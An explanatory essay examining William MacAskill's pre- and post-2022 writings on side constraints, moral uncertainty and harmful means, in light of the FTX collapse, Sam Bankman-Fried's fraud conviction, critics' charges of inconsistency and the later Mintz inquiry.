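# William MacAskill on FTX, side constraints and whether good ends justify harmful means

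## What MacAskill had written about harmful means before November 2022

William MacAskill is a Scottish moral philosopher who built his academic career at Oxford and helped to found effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most, and the movement around it. In 2012 he visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had lunch with Sam Bankman-Fried, an undergraduate who had recently become a vegan and wanted a job that would advance animal welfare. MacAskill suggested earning to give, the practice of taking a high-paying job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried went to the trading firm Jane Street Capital, then worked for a time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity MacAskill had helped to set up. He went on to start a trading firm, Alameda Research, and, in 2019, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Personal reflections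 on FTX* (2024), MacAskill accepts that he was Bankman-Fried's "entry point" into the movement.

Bankman-Fried's fortune peaked at about $26 billion on paper. FTX's founders used some of their money to finance the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised without pay. The fund based its grants on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Some of the money went to organisations close to MacAskill. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, lists commitments of $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. MacAskill responded that November that effective altruists had long opposed "ends justify the means" reasoning. He had been writing about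 harmful means for years, in academic papers, career advice and a popular book, and the limits he set were not the same in every text.

### Stealing in order to donate

To illustrate the concepts, suppose a trader at an investment firm can take £1 million from clients' accounts and give it to charity. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) estimates that the best ordinary charities save roughly four lives per £10,000. The stolen £1 million would therefore save about 400 people, but the clients would lose their savings.

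Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, counts only wellbeing and sums it impartially over everyone, so a client's loss and a stranger's rescue go into the same sum. Since the trader cannot be sure of the outcome, the sum has to use expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. If the trader's theft has a 60% chance of going unnoticed and saving 400 lives, that outcome adds 240 lives to the total.

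A naive utilitarian counts the 240 lives, subtracts something for the harm to the clients, and steals the money. More careful utilitarians also consider the other 40% of cases, in which the charity has to return the money and donors stop trusting it. They question the 60% figure too, because the trader made it up and wants to believe it.

A side constraint is a moral limit on what one may do to others, such as a ban on theft, that holds even when breaking it would produce more good. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* gives a more precise test. A view contains a constraint if it forbids an act even to prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. On such a view, the trader may not rob one client even to stop two colleagues from each robbing another. Common-sense morality includes many such constraints, and several philosophers have treated that as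 a decisive objection to consequentialism, though Portmore thinks a suitably revised consequentialism can accommodate them. A constraint can be absolute, or it can have a threshold of good above which it may be broken.

Finally, the trader may know every relevant fact and still not know whether the theft is wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call this moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about moral rather than descriptive matters. They think people who take ethics seriously are normally morally uncertain, and they ask how one should act when uncertain in this way.

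### The passages in *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism written for general readers, a few months before FTX failed. In the last chapter, which covers what readers might do, he addressed the question of doing harm for the sake of the long-term good. The November statement included images of these pages.

Before November 2022, MacAskill had written that the naive calculations people use to justify a harmful act are almost never correct in practice. He also wrote that it is plausible that doing harm is wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome.

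The practical claim is the firmer of the two, but it doesn't rule out a theft that the trader has correctly calculated would do more good than harm. Under it, the trader should assume, before looking at the figures, that such a calculation is very unlikely to be right. A utilitarian can accept this without giving up any part of utilitarianism. The moral claim rules out even a theft that really would do more good than harm, so it is a side constraint in the proper sense, but MacAskill put it forward only as plausible.

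The passages were not prominent in the book. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, reviewed it chapter by chapter for an academic journal and located its discussion of ethics in the first, eighth and ninth chapters. Plant's account of the last chapter covers priorities for longtermists and briefly mentions the advice on careers and charities before setting it aside. It has nothing on harmful means, although the review came out nine months after FTX's collapse. This suggests that side constraints were not a theme of the book, but it is hardly evidence that the passages were absent.

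Readers recognized that MacAskill generally opposed doing harm for good ends. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, an essay on his book from before the collapse, the philosopher Kieran Setiya took utilitarianism to imply that one should kill a million people if this cut the probability of human extinction by 0.0001% and had no other bad effects. With at least eight trillion future lives at stake, that reduction is worth eight million lives in expectation. Setiya was critical of the book's main argument, but he did not attribute this view to effective altruists, and described theirs as a "bounded altruism" that respects the rights of others. After the collapse, the political theorist Gwilym David Blunt, in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, also granted that the book contains an obligation to do no harm. He objected that this obligation is minimal, a kind of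 Hippocratic oath for donors with no professional body to enforce it. That description seems right, because MacAskill was writing about what a person should decide and said little there about who should check the decision.

### Hedging between moral theories

MacAskill had another reason to respect constraints, developed in his 2014 doctoral thesis and later papers, that doesn't require either of the book's claims to be certain. He argued that someone who thinks utilitarianism is probably true should still take into account the chance that it is false when deciding how to act.

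MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend maximising expected choice-worthiness as a default method. A theory's choice-worthiness score for an act represents how strong the reasons for doing it are, according to that theory. One multiplies each theory's score by one's confidence in the theory, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. This is the same calculation as expected value, with moral theories in place of outcomes.

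Suppose the trader is 80% confident in utilitarianism and 20% confident in a view on which people have rights against theft. Not stealing scores zero on both. Stealing scores +10 on utilitarianism, because the charity does more good with the money than the clients would have got from it, and −100 on the rights view, because it is a grave wrong. Weighted by the trader's confidence in each view, the total for stealing is 8 − 20 = −12, so the trader should not steal, despite being 80% confident that stealing is right. This result is attractive, and it shows why MacAskill could say that a committed consequentialist has reason to behave like someone who believes in rights. But the numbers are invented, and different ones could favour stealing.

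| Case | Utilitarianism (80%) | Rights view (20%) | Total for stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain | +10 | −100 | −12 |
| Huge gain, same penalty | +1,000 | −100 | +780 |
| Huge gain, penalty grows with it | +1,000 | −10,000 | −1,200 |
| Modest gain, rights view on a smaller scale | +10 | −10 | +6 |

With the penalty fixed at −100, the theft becomes the recommended act once the utilitarian score passes +25. Hedging therefore gives the trader a constraint that a large enough gain can override. To prevent this, the penalty would have to grow with the stakes and, at these levels of confidence, stay more than four times as large as the gain. A rights view might support a growing penalty if the gain is larger because the trader robs more people, since there are more victims and more wrongs. But if the gain is larger because the trader has found a better charity, it is hard to see why the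 wrong done to the same clients should get any worse.

The last row of the table raises a different problem because utilitarianism and the rights view have no common unit. MacAskill and his co-authors state explicitly that if a theory gives only the ratios between differences in choice-worthiness, we can multiply its scores by any positive number without changing the theory. So −100 and −10 may represent the same rights view, but which one we use determines whether the trader's calculation favours stealing. Someone has to set a conversion rate between the theories before doing the calculation, because neither theory supplies one.

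MacAskill and colleagues discuss what happens when someone gives some confidence to an absolute constraint, whose violation carries an infinite penalty that no finite gain could outweigh. Even slight confidence in such an extreme theory would then dictate everything the person did, a problem they call fanaticism. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, but has 1% confidence in a theory on which lying is infinitely worse than letting people die. Their main reply is that infinite values cause the same problem under ordinary factual uncertainty, so it is not specific to moral uncertainty. They also suggest treating the absolutist theory as a ranking of the options that doesn't measure how much worse lying is, and combining the theories by a voting method in which it cannot override the others. Another option is to assume that the absolutist and utilitarian theories agree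 about the importance of a lie, rather than about the importance of saving a life. Saving lives then has infinite importance on the utilitarian theory too.

MacAskill and his co-authors admit that this second exchange rate seems less natural than the usual one. But if Doug has even about 0.01 per cent confidence in it, one ninety-ninth of his confidence in absolutism, then under this method he should lie. They find this result reasonably intuitive, and for a lie that saves ten people it surely is. But it means that in MacAskill's most technical treatment of the subject, published two years before FTX failed, even an absolute prohibition gives way under moral uncertainty.

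MacAskill has since used a remark from *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2019) in self-defence. A footnote to the *Personal reflections* of April 2024 quotes its statement that, very roughly, maximising expected choice-worthiness leads to something like a "value-pluralist consequentialism-plus-side-constraints view". The journal Utilitas put the article online on 10 April 2019, three and a half years before the collapse, and that date alone is good evidence that MacAskill did not discover side constraints in November 2022.

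It is weaker evidence about how strong the constraints were. The sentence goes on to place heavy emphasis on consequences for the long-run future, where the numbers at stake are enormous. MacAskill's main aim in the article is to warn against drawing practical conclusions from moral uncertainty too quickly. In the abstract, he argues that moral uncertainty does not lead directly to particular verdicts, partly because there are several reasonable ways of comparing theories with one another. In an endnote, he considers someone who divides their confidence between two such comparisons. He concedes that the one with the higher stakes may decide the matter, though this begins to look like fanaticism if the person has very little confidence in it. The trader's calculation has the same weaknesses. The side constraints in "consequentialism-plus-side-constraints" are what the calculation tends to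 yield, so they depend on the numbers used in it.

### The 2017 article on harmful jobs

MacAskill had also addressed harmful means in career advice. He and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which helps people choose careers that do good, and the organisation's index dates their article on harmful jobs to June 2017. In it they consider a question close to the trader's, whether someone may take a job that does harm, for instance in a questionable part of finance, in order to donate the salary.

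In 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, MacAskill and Todd argue that taking a harmful job is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater than the harms. They start with the example of killing one person to give their organs to five others, which almost everyone rejects, and then give five reasons for rejecting harmful careers as well. Such work may violate rights. It has hidden costs, including damage to one's character and to the reputation of any movement one belongs to. People who think they have found a hugely beneficial harm have probably overestimated the benefit, since the highest estimates tend to be the most mistaken. Moral uncertainty is also a reason for caution, since under a quarter of 931 philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Finally, there is usually a harmless alternative job that is almost as good.

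Their standard example of an impermissible harm, a banker who commits fraud, is especially awkward for Bankman-Fried. They contrast this banker with one who is merely overpaid.

But the article allows exceptions. MacAskill and Todd write that almost all ethicists regard rights as "not absolute", and that most would agree to killing one person if it saved 100,000. They cite Oskar Schindler, who protected 1,200 Jewish workers by running munitions factories for the Nazis. Their rough impression of the philosophical literature is that many people would permit a harm if the benefits were 100 times larger, while more consequentialist people might accept 10 times and stricter believers in rights might want more than 1,000. Below the threshold, they write, one should ask whether the harm is a means to the good end, whether the victims consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.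 If the job uses people as a means, or the victims don't consent, that is normally enough to rule it out. Above the threshold, if one is highly confident in the estimate, they consider the objections from rights "plausibly outweighed".

Under this procedure, taking customers' deposits fails the test on both means and consent, so only the threshold could justify it. MacAskill and Todd note that the threshold figures assume certainty about the size of the harms and benefits. They say real uncertainty calls for much more caution, especially when doing the harm would let someone keep money, influence or status.

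It is harder to establish how much of this was in the 2017 text, because 80,000 Hours has reworded it since November 2022. The example of the fraudulent banker and the sentence about killing one to save 100,000 were both there by the time of the collapse. The article's opening summary now also advises readers to avoid actions within a job that seem very wrong to common sense, even if they expect them to do more good. This advice is the most relevant to Bankman-Fried, because running an exchange is lawful and his offence was in what he did at work. It is missing from an earlier version of the summary reproduced by Giving Compass, a website for donors. MacAskill should get credit for a strong presumption against harmful careers in 2017 and for condemning fraud in passing, but the explicit rule about conduct within a career looks like a later addition.

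### When the stakes are very high

Schindler's case is an emergency, and thresholds of this sort seem harmless so long as emergencies are rare. Strong longtermism challenges that assumption. Greaves and colleagues define it as the view that, in a great many of the choices we face, what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. They argue for it largely with arithmetic. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion. If £1 billion in grants could lower the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence by 0.001%, a donation of £10,000 would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, whereas the same sum given to an ordinary charity would save four.

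Greaves and colleagues think we have a duty to act on this, and they argue for it without assuming consequentialism. They propose that we are morally required to take an action when its effects are much better than those of any other and the difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. On this view, someone need not ruin their clothes wading into a pond to fetch a child's football, but must do so if the child is drowning.

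Read on its own, the principle mentions sacrifices by the agent but not wrongs to other people. The trader who steals £10,000 for a longtermist charity, at little personal risk, seems to satisfy it. Nothing suggests that the authors had such a case in mind. They recommend actions such as asteroid defence and pandemic research, which involve no theft, and they use the principle to answer people who think that doing good is optional.

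*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the longer academic paper by Greaves and MacAskill behind the chapter, does discuss constraints. In the 2019 working paper, they argued that when the stakes are very high, constraints and personal prerogatives tend to be insignificant by comparison, so one ought to do whatever is best. In the 2021 revision, they limited the argument to choices where no serious side constraint rules out the best option. The 2019 wording is the closest MacAskill came in print to the view that critics later attributed to the movement. The narrower wording appeared more than a year before FTX failed, so the scandal cannot have prompted it.

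Even the narrower wording doesn't settle what to do when a serious constraint applies and the stakes are astronomical. The thresholds in the article on harmful jobs suggest an uncomfortable answer. Suppose the trader takes £10,000 from a client and uses it for a donation that really is worth 10,000 lives. The client's loss is far less than a death, so the benefit exceeds the harm by much more than 1,000 to one, which meets even the strictest threshold MacAskill and Todd mention. Under longtermist estimates, every working day would count as an emergency. Two objections to the theft remain: MacAskill and Todd require high confidence in the estimate, and *What We Owe the Future* warns that such calculations are almost never correct. No one can have high confidence in a figure like 0.001%. But if a trader had it anyway, little in these texts would rule out the theft except the claim that harm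 is plausibly wrong even when it brings the best outcome.

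## November 2022: the collapse, MacAskill's statement and the charge of inconsistency

### The collapse

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that about 40% of Alameda Research's $14.6 billion in assets was FTT, a token FTX had created. This was alarming because the token would be worth very little if FTX failed. A few days later Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its FTT, worth about $529 million. The price fell, and customers withdrew about $6 billion before FTX stopped processing withdrawals. Binance agreed on 8 November to buy FTX, then backed out the next day. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than 100 affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy.

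An exchange that keeps its customers' deposits can survive a rush of withdrawals like this by returning the money. FTX could not, because it had passed billions of dollars of deposits to Alameda, which its own terms of service forbade. The judge who later sentenced Bankman-Fried put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

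The people who ran the Future Fund resigned in an open letter on Thursday 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). MacAskill was one of five signatories. In the letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues questioned the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses that had paid for the fund. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and warned grantees that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments.

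### MacAskill's statement

MacAskill published his statement as a Twitter thread on 11 November and reposted it the next day on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customer deposits to bail out Alameda. He based this on public evidence: press reports, FTX's terms of service, and a deleted tweet in which Bankman-Fried said that FTX never invested customers' deposits. He promised to apologise if new information vindicated the company.

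The condemnation that followed therefore began with "if". This was reasonable on the day of the bankruptcy, and the condition has since been met in full. After Bankman-Fried's conviction in 2023, a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*). An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. MacAskill's condition did not require a court ruling, however, because it covered fraud "whether illegal or not".

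If there had been fraud, MacAskill wrote, those responsible had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". This goes further than saying that the movement's members disapproved of fraud, because it claims that the movement's principles forbid it. In support, he wrote that the community had for years stressed integrity, honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints, and that Bankman-Fried had not listened and must have thought himself above such things. MacAskill said that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. He wrote that ambition to improve the world in no way justified fraud, and told anyone who thought they were the exception, "you're duping yourself."

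People inside and outside the movement had warned that someone might misuse its ideas to do harm. MacAskill had thought this danger speculative and unlikely, but now he wrote, "I was probably wrong." He added that he would be ashamed if the goodwill FTX drew from his ideas had helped to launder fraud.

As evidence that the movement had long held these views, MacAskill cited four texts in the thread: the pages from *What We Owe the Future*, a passage from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles, and a recent essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He did not cite the 2017 article on harmful jobs, which includes the example of the fraudulent banker.

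### Karnofsky's warning

Karnofsky (2022) had published the essay, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, ten weeks earlier, on 2 September. He argues that maximizing any one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximize good, which they can't reliably define or measure. They also disagree deeply about it, for example about whether a long-run future with more people in it is better or worse.

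Honesty is one of Karnofsky's main examples. He writes that it is unclear whether utilitarianism tells people to keep a promise when breaking it would free them to do something more useful. If 80% of the movement's utilitarians decided that their theory supports honesty and 20% decided that it doesn't, he thinks the community would have noticeably low integrity. The behaviour of the 20% might also change the calculation for everyone else, because honesty works better where it is common. Karnofsky believed that effective altruists had unusually high integrity, but he guessed that this was "more despite utilitarianism than because of it". He credited their good judgment and moderation, and worried that these might prove fragile as the movement grew.

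MacAskill could fairly cite this as proof that a leading effective altruist had warned against single-minded maximizing before the collapse, though the warning came only ten weeks earlier, not "years". The warning also fits badly with the claim that a fraudster would have abandoned the movement's principles. If Karnofsky is right, someone who commits fraud in order to do the most good has kept the movement's core idea and dropped the reservations that other members bring to it from elsewhere.

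### The charge of inconsistency

Within days, philosophers and journalists were asking whether MacAskill could consistently reject "ends justify the means" reasoning. The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* explains why his statement "struck some as odd". MacAskill had described effective altruists as people who use reason and evidence to work out how to do as much good as possible, and then act on the answer. If the evidence favours breaking a common-sense rule, it is hard to see why such a person should keep it. Bankman-Fried's mistake would then be that he broke the rules ineptly and had little left to donate. The essay adds that earning to give already relies on this kind of argument, because it justifies a job in finance as a means to doing good.

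This last point shows that nobody can take the slogan literally, since almost everything people do on purpose is a means that some end justifies. The philosopher Peter Singer (2022), whose work on famine helped to inspire the movement, defended effective altruists over the scandal that month, writing that "sometimes the end really does justify the means". MacAskill's slogan sounds like the opposite, but he need not disagree with Singer if he was talking only about reasoning that excuses serious wrongs to other people.

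*FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, asks how a movement with utilitarian origins can accurately claim to emphasise common-sense constraints. The post accepts that utilitarians since Bentham have tried to narrow the gap between their theory and ordinary morality, and that effective altruism can coherently limit how one may help others. But it questions whether MacAskill believes in such limits. He had written that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when this brings the best outcome, but the post argues that a philosopher of his ability could think of compelling counterexamples "in a heartbeat". It therefore concludes that effective altruism in practice is "something utilitarian-like", and that nobody should be surprised when it departs from common-sense morality.

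The counterexamples count against an absolute ban on harm, but not against a constraint with a threshold, like the one MacAskill and Todd described in 2017. Daily Nous therefore has a stronger case for doubting the simple form of the claim than for suggesting that MacAskill held no such view.

Two days after the thread, Eric Schliesser (2022) made a different complaint in *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism*, published on the blog Crooked Timber. He criticized the way utilitarians investigate their failures, though he expressly did not blame utilitarianism for the apparent fraud. He argues that utilitarians have had a part in coercive eugenics, imperialism and a range of misguided policies, and that afterwards they blame bad practitioners, false beliefs or the wrong sort of utilitarianism. In his view, they never ask whether the theory itself tends to make people who use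 it outside the seminar room dangerous to others. Schliesser calls this a failure to consider the theory's "inductive risk", and he finds it odd in people who specialize in tracking consequences.

Schliesser thought MacAskill's thread repeated the pattern, because MacAskill blamed Bankman-Fried's integrity and not "the underlying tool". MacAskill also described the misuse of such ideas as something he had thought speculative, as though history had no examples, and did not mention the lunch at which he had recommended earning to give. Schliesser is right about the omission and the emphasis on Bankman-Fried's character. But he also predicted that MacAskill would learn no serious lesson, which is harsh, since MacAskill admitted in the thread that he had probably been wrong about this danger and called on the community to think about how to prevent a repeat.

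Schliesser also questioned in passing whether MacAskill's statement was sincere. Utilitarians have long debated "esoteric morality", the idea that it may be right to hide one's moral views from the public when openness would do harm. A utilitarian who secretly approved of fraud would therefore have good reason to denounce it. No public statement could settle this doubt, because a sincere denial and a tactical one would read the same. What MacAskill wrote before FTX collapsed is better evidence of his views.

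The journalist Eric Levitz examined that evidence in New York Magazine. He accepted that effective altruists had long rejected the view that good ends justify any means, and that the 2017 article supported what MacAskill said. He thought the movement bore little responsibility for the theft, since professional investors had missed it too. But he pointed to the article's "escape clauses", above all the case of killing one person to save 100,000. Levitz argued that Bankman-Fried could reasonably have thought his own circumstances exceptional, because hardly any follower of an altruistic movement ever makes $16 billion. If killing is permissible in that case, he asked, why not cheat some crypto investors to feed the poor? He concluded that effective altruism invites such reasoning "no matter how loudly EAs disavow such logic".

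The article allows exceptions, and the thread says that anyone who claims one is fooling themselves. Both can be true, although this looks like the most damaging version of the charge. Suppose that one in 1,000 apparent opportunities for a beneficial fraud is genuine, and that people judge such cases correctly 95% of the time. Out of 100,000 cases, they will recognise 95 of the 100 genuine ones and wrongly approve 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2% of those who believe they have found an exception will be right. These figures are invented, but they show how someone can believe that exceptions exist and still tell everyone who claims to have found one to stop.

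### The case for firm rules

Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, developed this into a general reply in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (2022), on the same day as MacAskill's thread. He compares the naive utilitarian to an archer who ignores the wind, aims straight at the target and misses. A better archer aims to one side. An onlooker may think this archer has given up on the target, but aiming to one side is the best way to hit it. Similarly, a utilitarian who refuses to steal, even when they estimate that stealing would do more good, is still trying to do the most good.

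The wind, in this comparison, is everything that distorts a person's estimates. Chappell borrows a list from the philosopher J. L. Mackie: people lack the time and information to calculate well, self-interest bends their judgment, and even a justified violation sets a precedent for unjustified ones. Most people who think they are the rare exception are therefore wrong. Even when a rough calculation favours violating someone's rights, Chappell thinks the true expected value of doing so is extremely negative, because such calculations mislead so often. The EA Forum post *Consequentialism does not endorse frauding to give* adds drawbacks specific to fraud. The fraudster may have to forfeit the money, loses the reputation needed to do good later, and damages any movement they belong to.

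Some invented figures show how the correction works. Suppose a fraudster expects a 90% chance of gaining 10 units of good and a 10% chance of losing 8. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = +8.2, so the fraud looks worthwhile. But if the true chance of success is 30%, and lost trust raises the cost of failure to 20, the expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11.

| Estimate | Chance of success | Gain | Loss | Expected value |
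|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster's own | 90% | 10 | 8 | +8.2 |
| Corrected for lost trust only | 90% | 10 | 20 | +7 |
| Corrected for overconfidence only | 30% | 10 | 8 | −2.6 |
| Corrected for both | 30% | 10 | 20 | −11 |
| Corrected for both, with a larger gain | 30% | 100 | 20 | +16 |

Reminding the fraudster about trust makes little difference, because someone who expects to succeed gives hardly any weight to the harm that failure would cause. Overconfidence causes most of the damage, and it is the error the fraudster is least able to detect, because the fraudster is checking their own estimate. That is a strong reason to follow a rule instead of attempting a more careful calculation.

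But it is a reason to distrust the figures, not to think that fraud is wrong whatever they are. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, the fraud has positive expected value whenever the true chance of success is above two thirds. With a gain of 100, it does even at 30%, and longtermists can easily find large gains. According to one argument on the EA Forum, if the future has almost infinite value and artificial intelligence is likely to destroy it within 20 or 30 years, then stealing to fund AI safety has positive expected value, because the harm from broken rules has so little time to build up. Chappell could answer that nobody should trust a calculation with inputs like those. That seems right, but it is still an objection to the inputs rather than to fraud itself.

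The Prindle Institute essay identifies another weakness. If fraud is wrong because exposure ruins the cause, the wrong seems to lie in how other people react, and a fraudster who expects to keep the secret can easily conclude that there is no problem. A prudent utilitarian will reply that the fraudster's confidence in keeping the secret is also unreliable, but this doesn't address fraud that does stay secret.

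A fraudster calculates that a successful scheme costs the customers nothing, because the money is back before they notice. Someone who believes in a side constraint thinks the fraudster wronged the customers by taking it. The law treats fraud similarly. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges replied that he had defrauded FTX's customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. A rule-following consequentialist thinks that a fraudster who pays everyone back took a reckless risk and was lucky.

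Chappell accepts that one can imagine exceptions, such as a ticking bomb, and points out that moderate believers in constraints accept them too. But those moderates allow a constraint to be broken only when the benefit exceeds a threshold, whereas for a utilitarian any net gain justifies breaking it, provided the estimate is sound.

### Which claim the slogan makes

MacAskill's slogan could therefore express either of the two claims in his book, the practical one about unreliable calculations or the moral one about harm itself. His wording mostly supports the practical claim, since "clear-thinking" and "duping yourself" both concern errors of reasoning. Respect for common-sense constraints fits either claim, because a consequentialist can respect them as reliable rules. His statement that ambition "in no way justifies fraud" sounds more like the moral claim, but he never says in the thread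 that fraud would be wrong even if it really did the most good. He comes closest in the attached pages of his book, where he presents the moral claim only as plausible.

Karnofsky had gone further in the essay that MacAskill cited, doubting that any argument about maximizing correctly would persuade enough people to keep a community honest. He also wrote that honesty is good in itself as well as useful, and that he would have trouble being comfortable with a dishonest conclusion even if the reasoning for it seemed good.

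The charge of inconsistency fails if the slogan is read as the practical claim, because a person can be close to utilitarian in theory and still refuse, as a policy, to act on calculations that favour fraud. But the critics were right that the slogan sounded like a stronger claim. A customer who had just lost their savings would have taken "strongly oppose" to mean that nobody may steal from them for a good cause, which is the moral claim that MacAskill had not firmly made.

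## What MacAskill later said had been missed, from 2023 onward

### The delay and the Mintz inquiry

MacAskill meant to discuss FTX publicly soon after it collapsed, but he did not do so at length until April 2024. He drafted a blog post within weeks, but his own legal advisers strongly opposed publishing it because they had seen people suffer for talking about ongoing cases. They told him things would be clearer by January 2023, then kept pushing the date back.

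By March 2023 MacAskill felt comfortable speaking and had a post ready. By then the law firm Mintz was investigating FTX's relationship with Effective Ventures (EV), which had commissioned the inquiry. EV was the charity that housed several of the movement's organisations, and MacAskill was on its board. He recalls in *Personal reflections on FTX* that Mintz told him something to the effect that his draft was on the line where the firm would consider resigning, because his public statements might influence what other witnesses said. EV generally wanted to follow Mintz's view but could not share its legal advice with him, so he found it hard to judge for himself.

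While he waited, MacAskill published *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), a long Forum post on who decides what in the movement. He gave his fuller account of FTX in two podcasts and a set of Forum comments. He spoke to the writer Sam Harris on the Making Sense episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (2024), released on 1 April, and to Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), released on 16 April.

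EV had announced the outcome of the inquiry on 13 December 2023 in Zach Robinson's post *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. Mintz finished the inquiry in September, after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), writing for Mintz, confirmed this finding the next day and added that it matched the evidence at the trial, where three of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues testified that only they and he had known. Britain's charity regulator ran a separate inquiry and found that EV's trustees had taken appropriate steps to protect its funds, according to *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*.

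These findings clear EV's leaders of knowing about the fraud, but they don't settle whether the leaders should have been warier of Bankman-Fried, the question many people in the movement wanted answered. EV did not publish Mintz's report, citing witness confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check what Mintz learned about earlier warnings. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, EV's leadership acknowledged that some people had felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed".

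Commenters disagreed about the silence. One thought the lawyers were right, because any early statement would have sounded defensive and tied the movement more closely to the crime. Another replied that companies in a scandal usually get rid of everyone near it, guilty or not. Effective altruists had declined to do that to MacAskill and his colleagues, so the commenter thought they could not cite corporate practice as a reason to refuse a public investigation. That seems a fair objection to EV's secrecy, though it applies less to MacAskill personally, because he was following legal advice he could not fully see.

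### The warnings from Alameda

In early 2018 Alameda Research was losing money, and several of its managers told Bankman-Fried they would leave unless he let them buy him out. He refused and they left. MacAskill calls this a management dispute. He says he heard about it only afterwards, mostly from people who had left or reduced their investment, and took no view on who was right. They told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return. MacAskill now thinks this foreshadowed FTX's collapse. At the time, he concluded that Alameda was a folly that would fail.

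TIME had published a more serious version in March 2023. Citing emails and four people familiar with the conversations, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that at least three people cautioned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. One was Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder and a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to TIME's sources, she raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his taking sole ownership of the firm after promising otherwise, and his inappropriate relationships with subordinates. The managers had prepared a document for their confrontation with Bankman-Fried that accused him of "misreporting numbers" and said that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". In an email that TIME reviewed, someone wrote that they had taken their worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness to MacAskill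 and that he had dismissed them as "rumor". MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing the inquiry.

The two accounts conflict on specific points. TIME's sources say people told MacAskill about inappropriate relationships, but he told Clearer Thinking that he had heard of only one relationship and nothing bad about it. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay on the phone. MacAskill says he doesn't remember threatening anyone. He contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation had been heated but did not think he meant to intimidate them. MacAskill remembers the conversation being about a different issue, which one commenter found very hard to believe.

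Another commenter noticed that MacAskill's summaries of the warnings cover only Bankman-Fried's competence and attitude to risk, and asked him whether people had also raised ethical concerns. That question matters more than what to call the dispute, because a warning that a founder lies is relevant to anyone who might vouch for him, while one about poor management is relevant to his investors.

MacAskill gives several reasons for discounting what he had heard. The investor most closely involved in the dispute kept some money in Alameda. Alameda then prospered, although its critics had expected it to fail, and leading venture capital firms backed FTX. Former critics advised the Future Fund, took its grants or traded on FTX, and one had most of his life savings there. A former employee who had predicted disaster wrote in 2023 of having "conceded epistemic defeat" by the time FTX was thriving.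 MacAskill showed a draft of his account to several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

A commenter called the continued involvement of former critics "completely meaningless" as evidence, because staying close to FTX also kept them close to its money. That is a good reason to discount those who accepted grants or advised the fund, but it doesn't explain why people with a grievance against Bankman-Fried would leave their own savings with him. They probably believed the company was sound. MacAskill also had a financial incentive to stay close to FTX, since the Future Fund financed organisations close to him.

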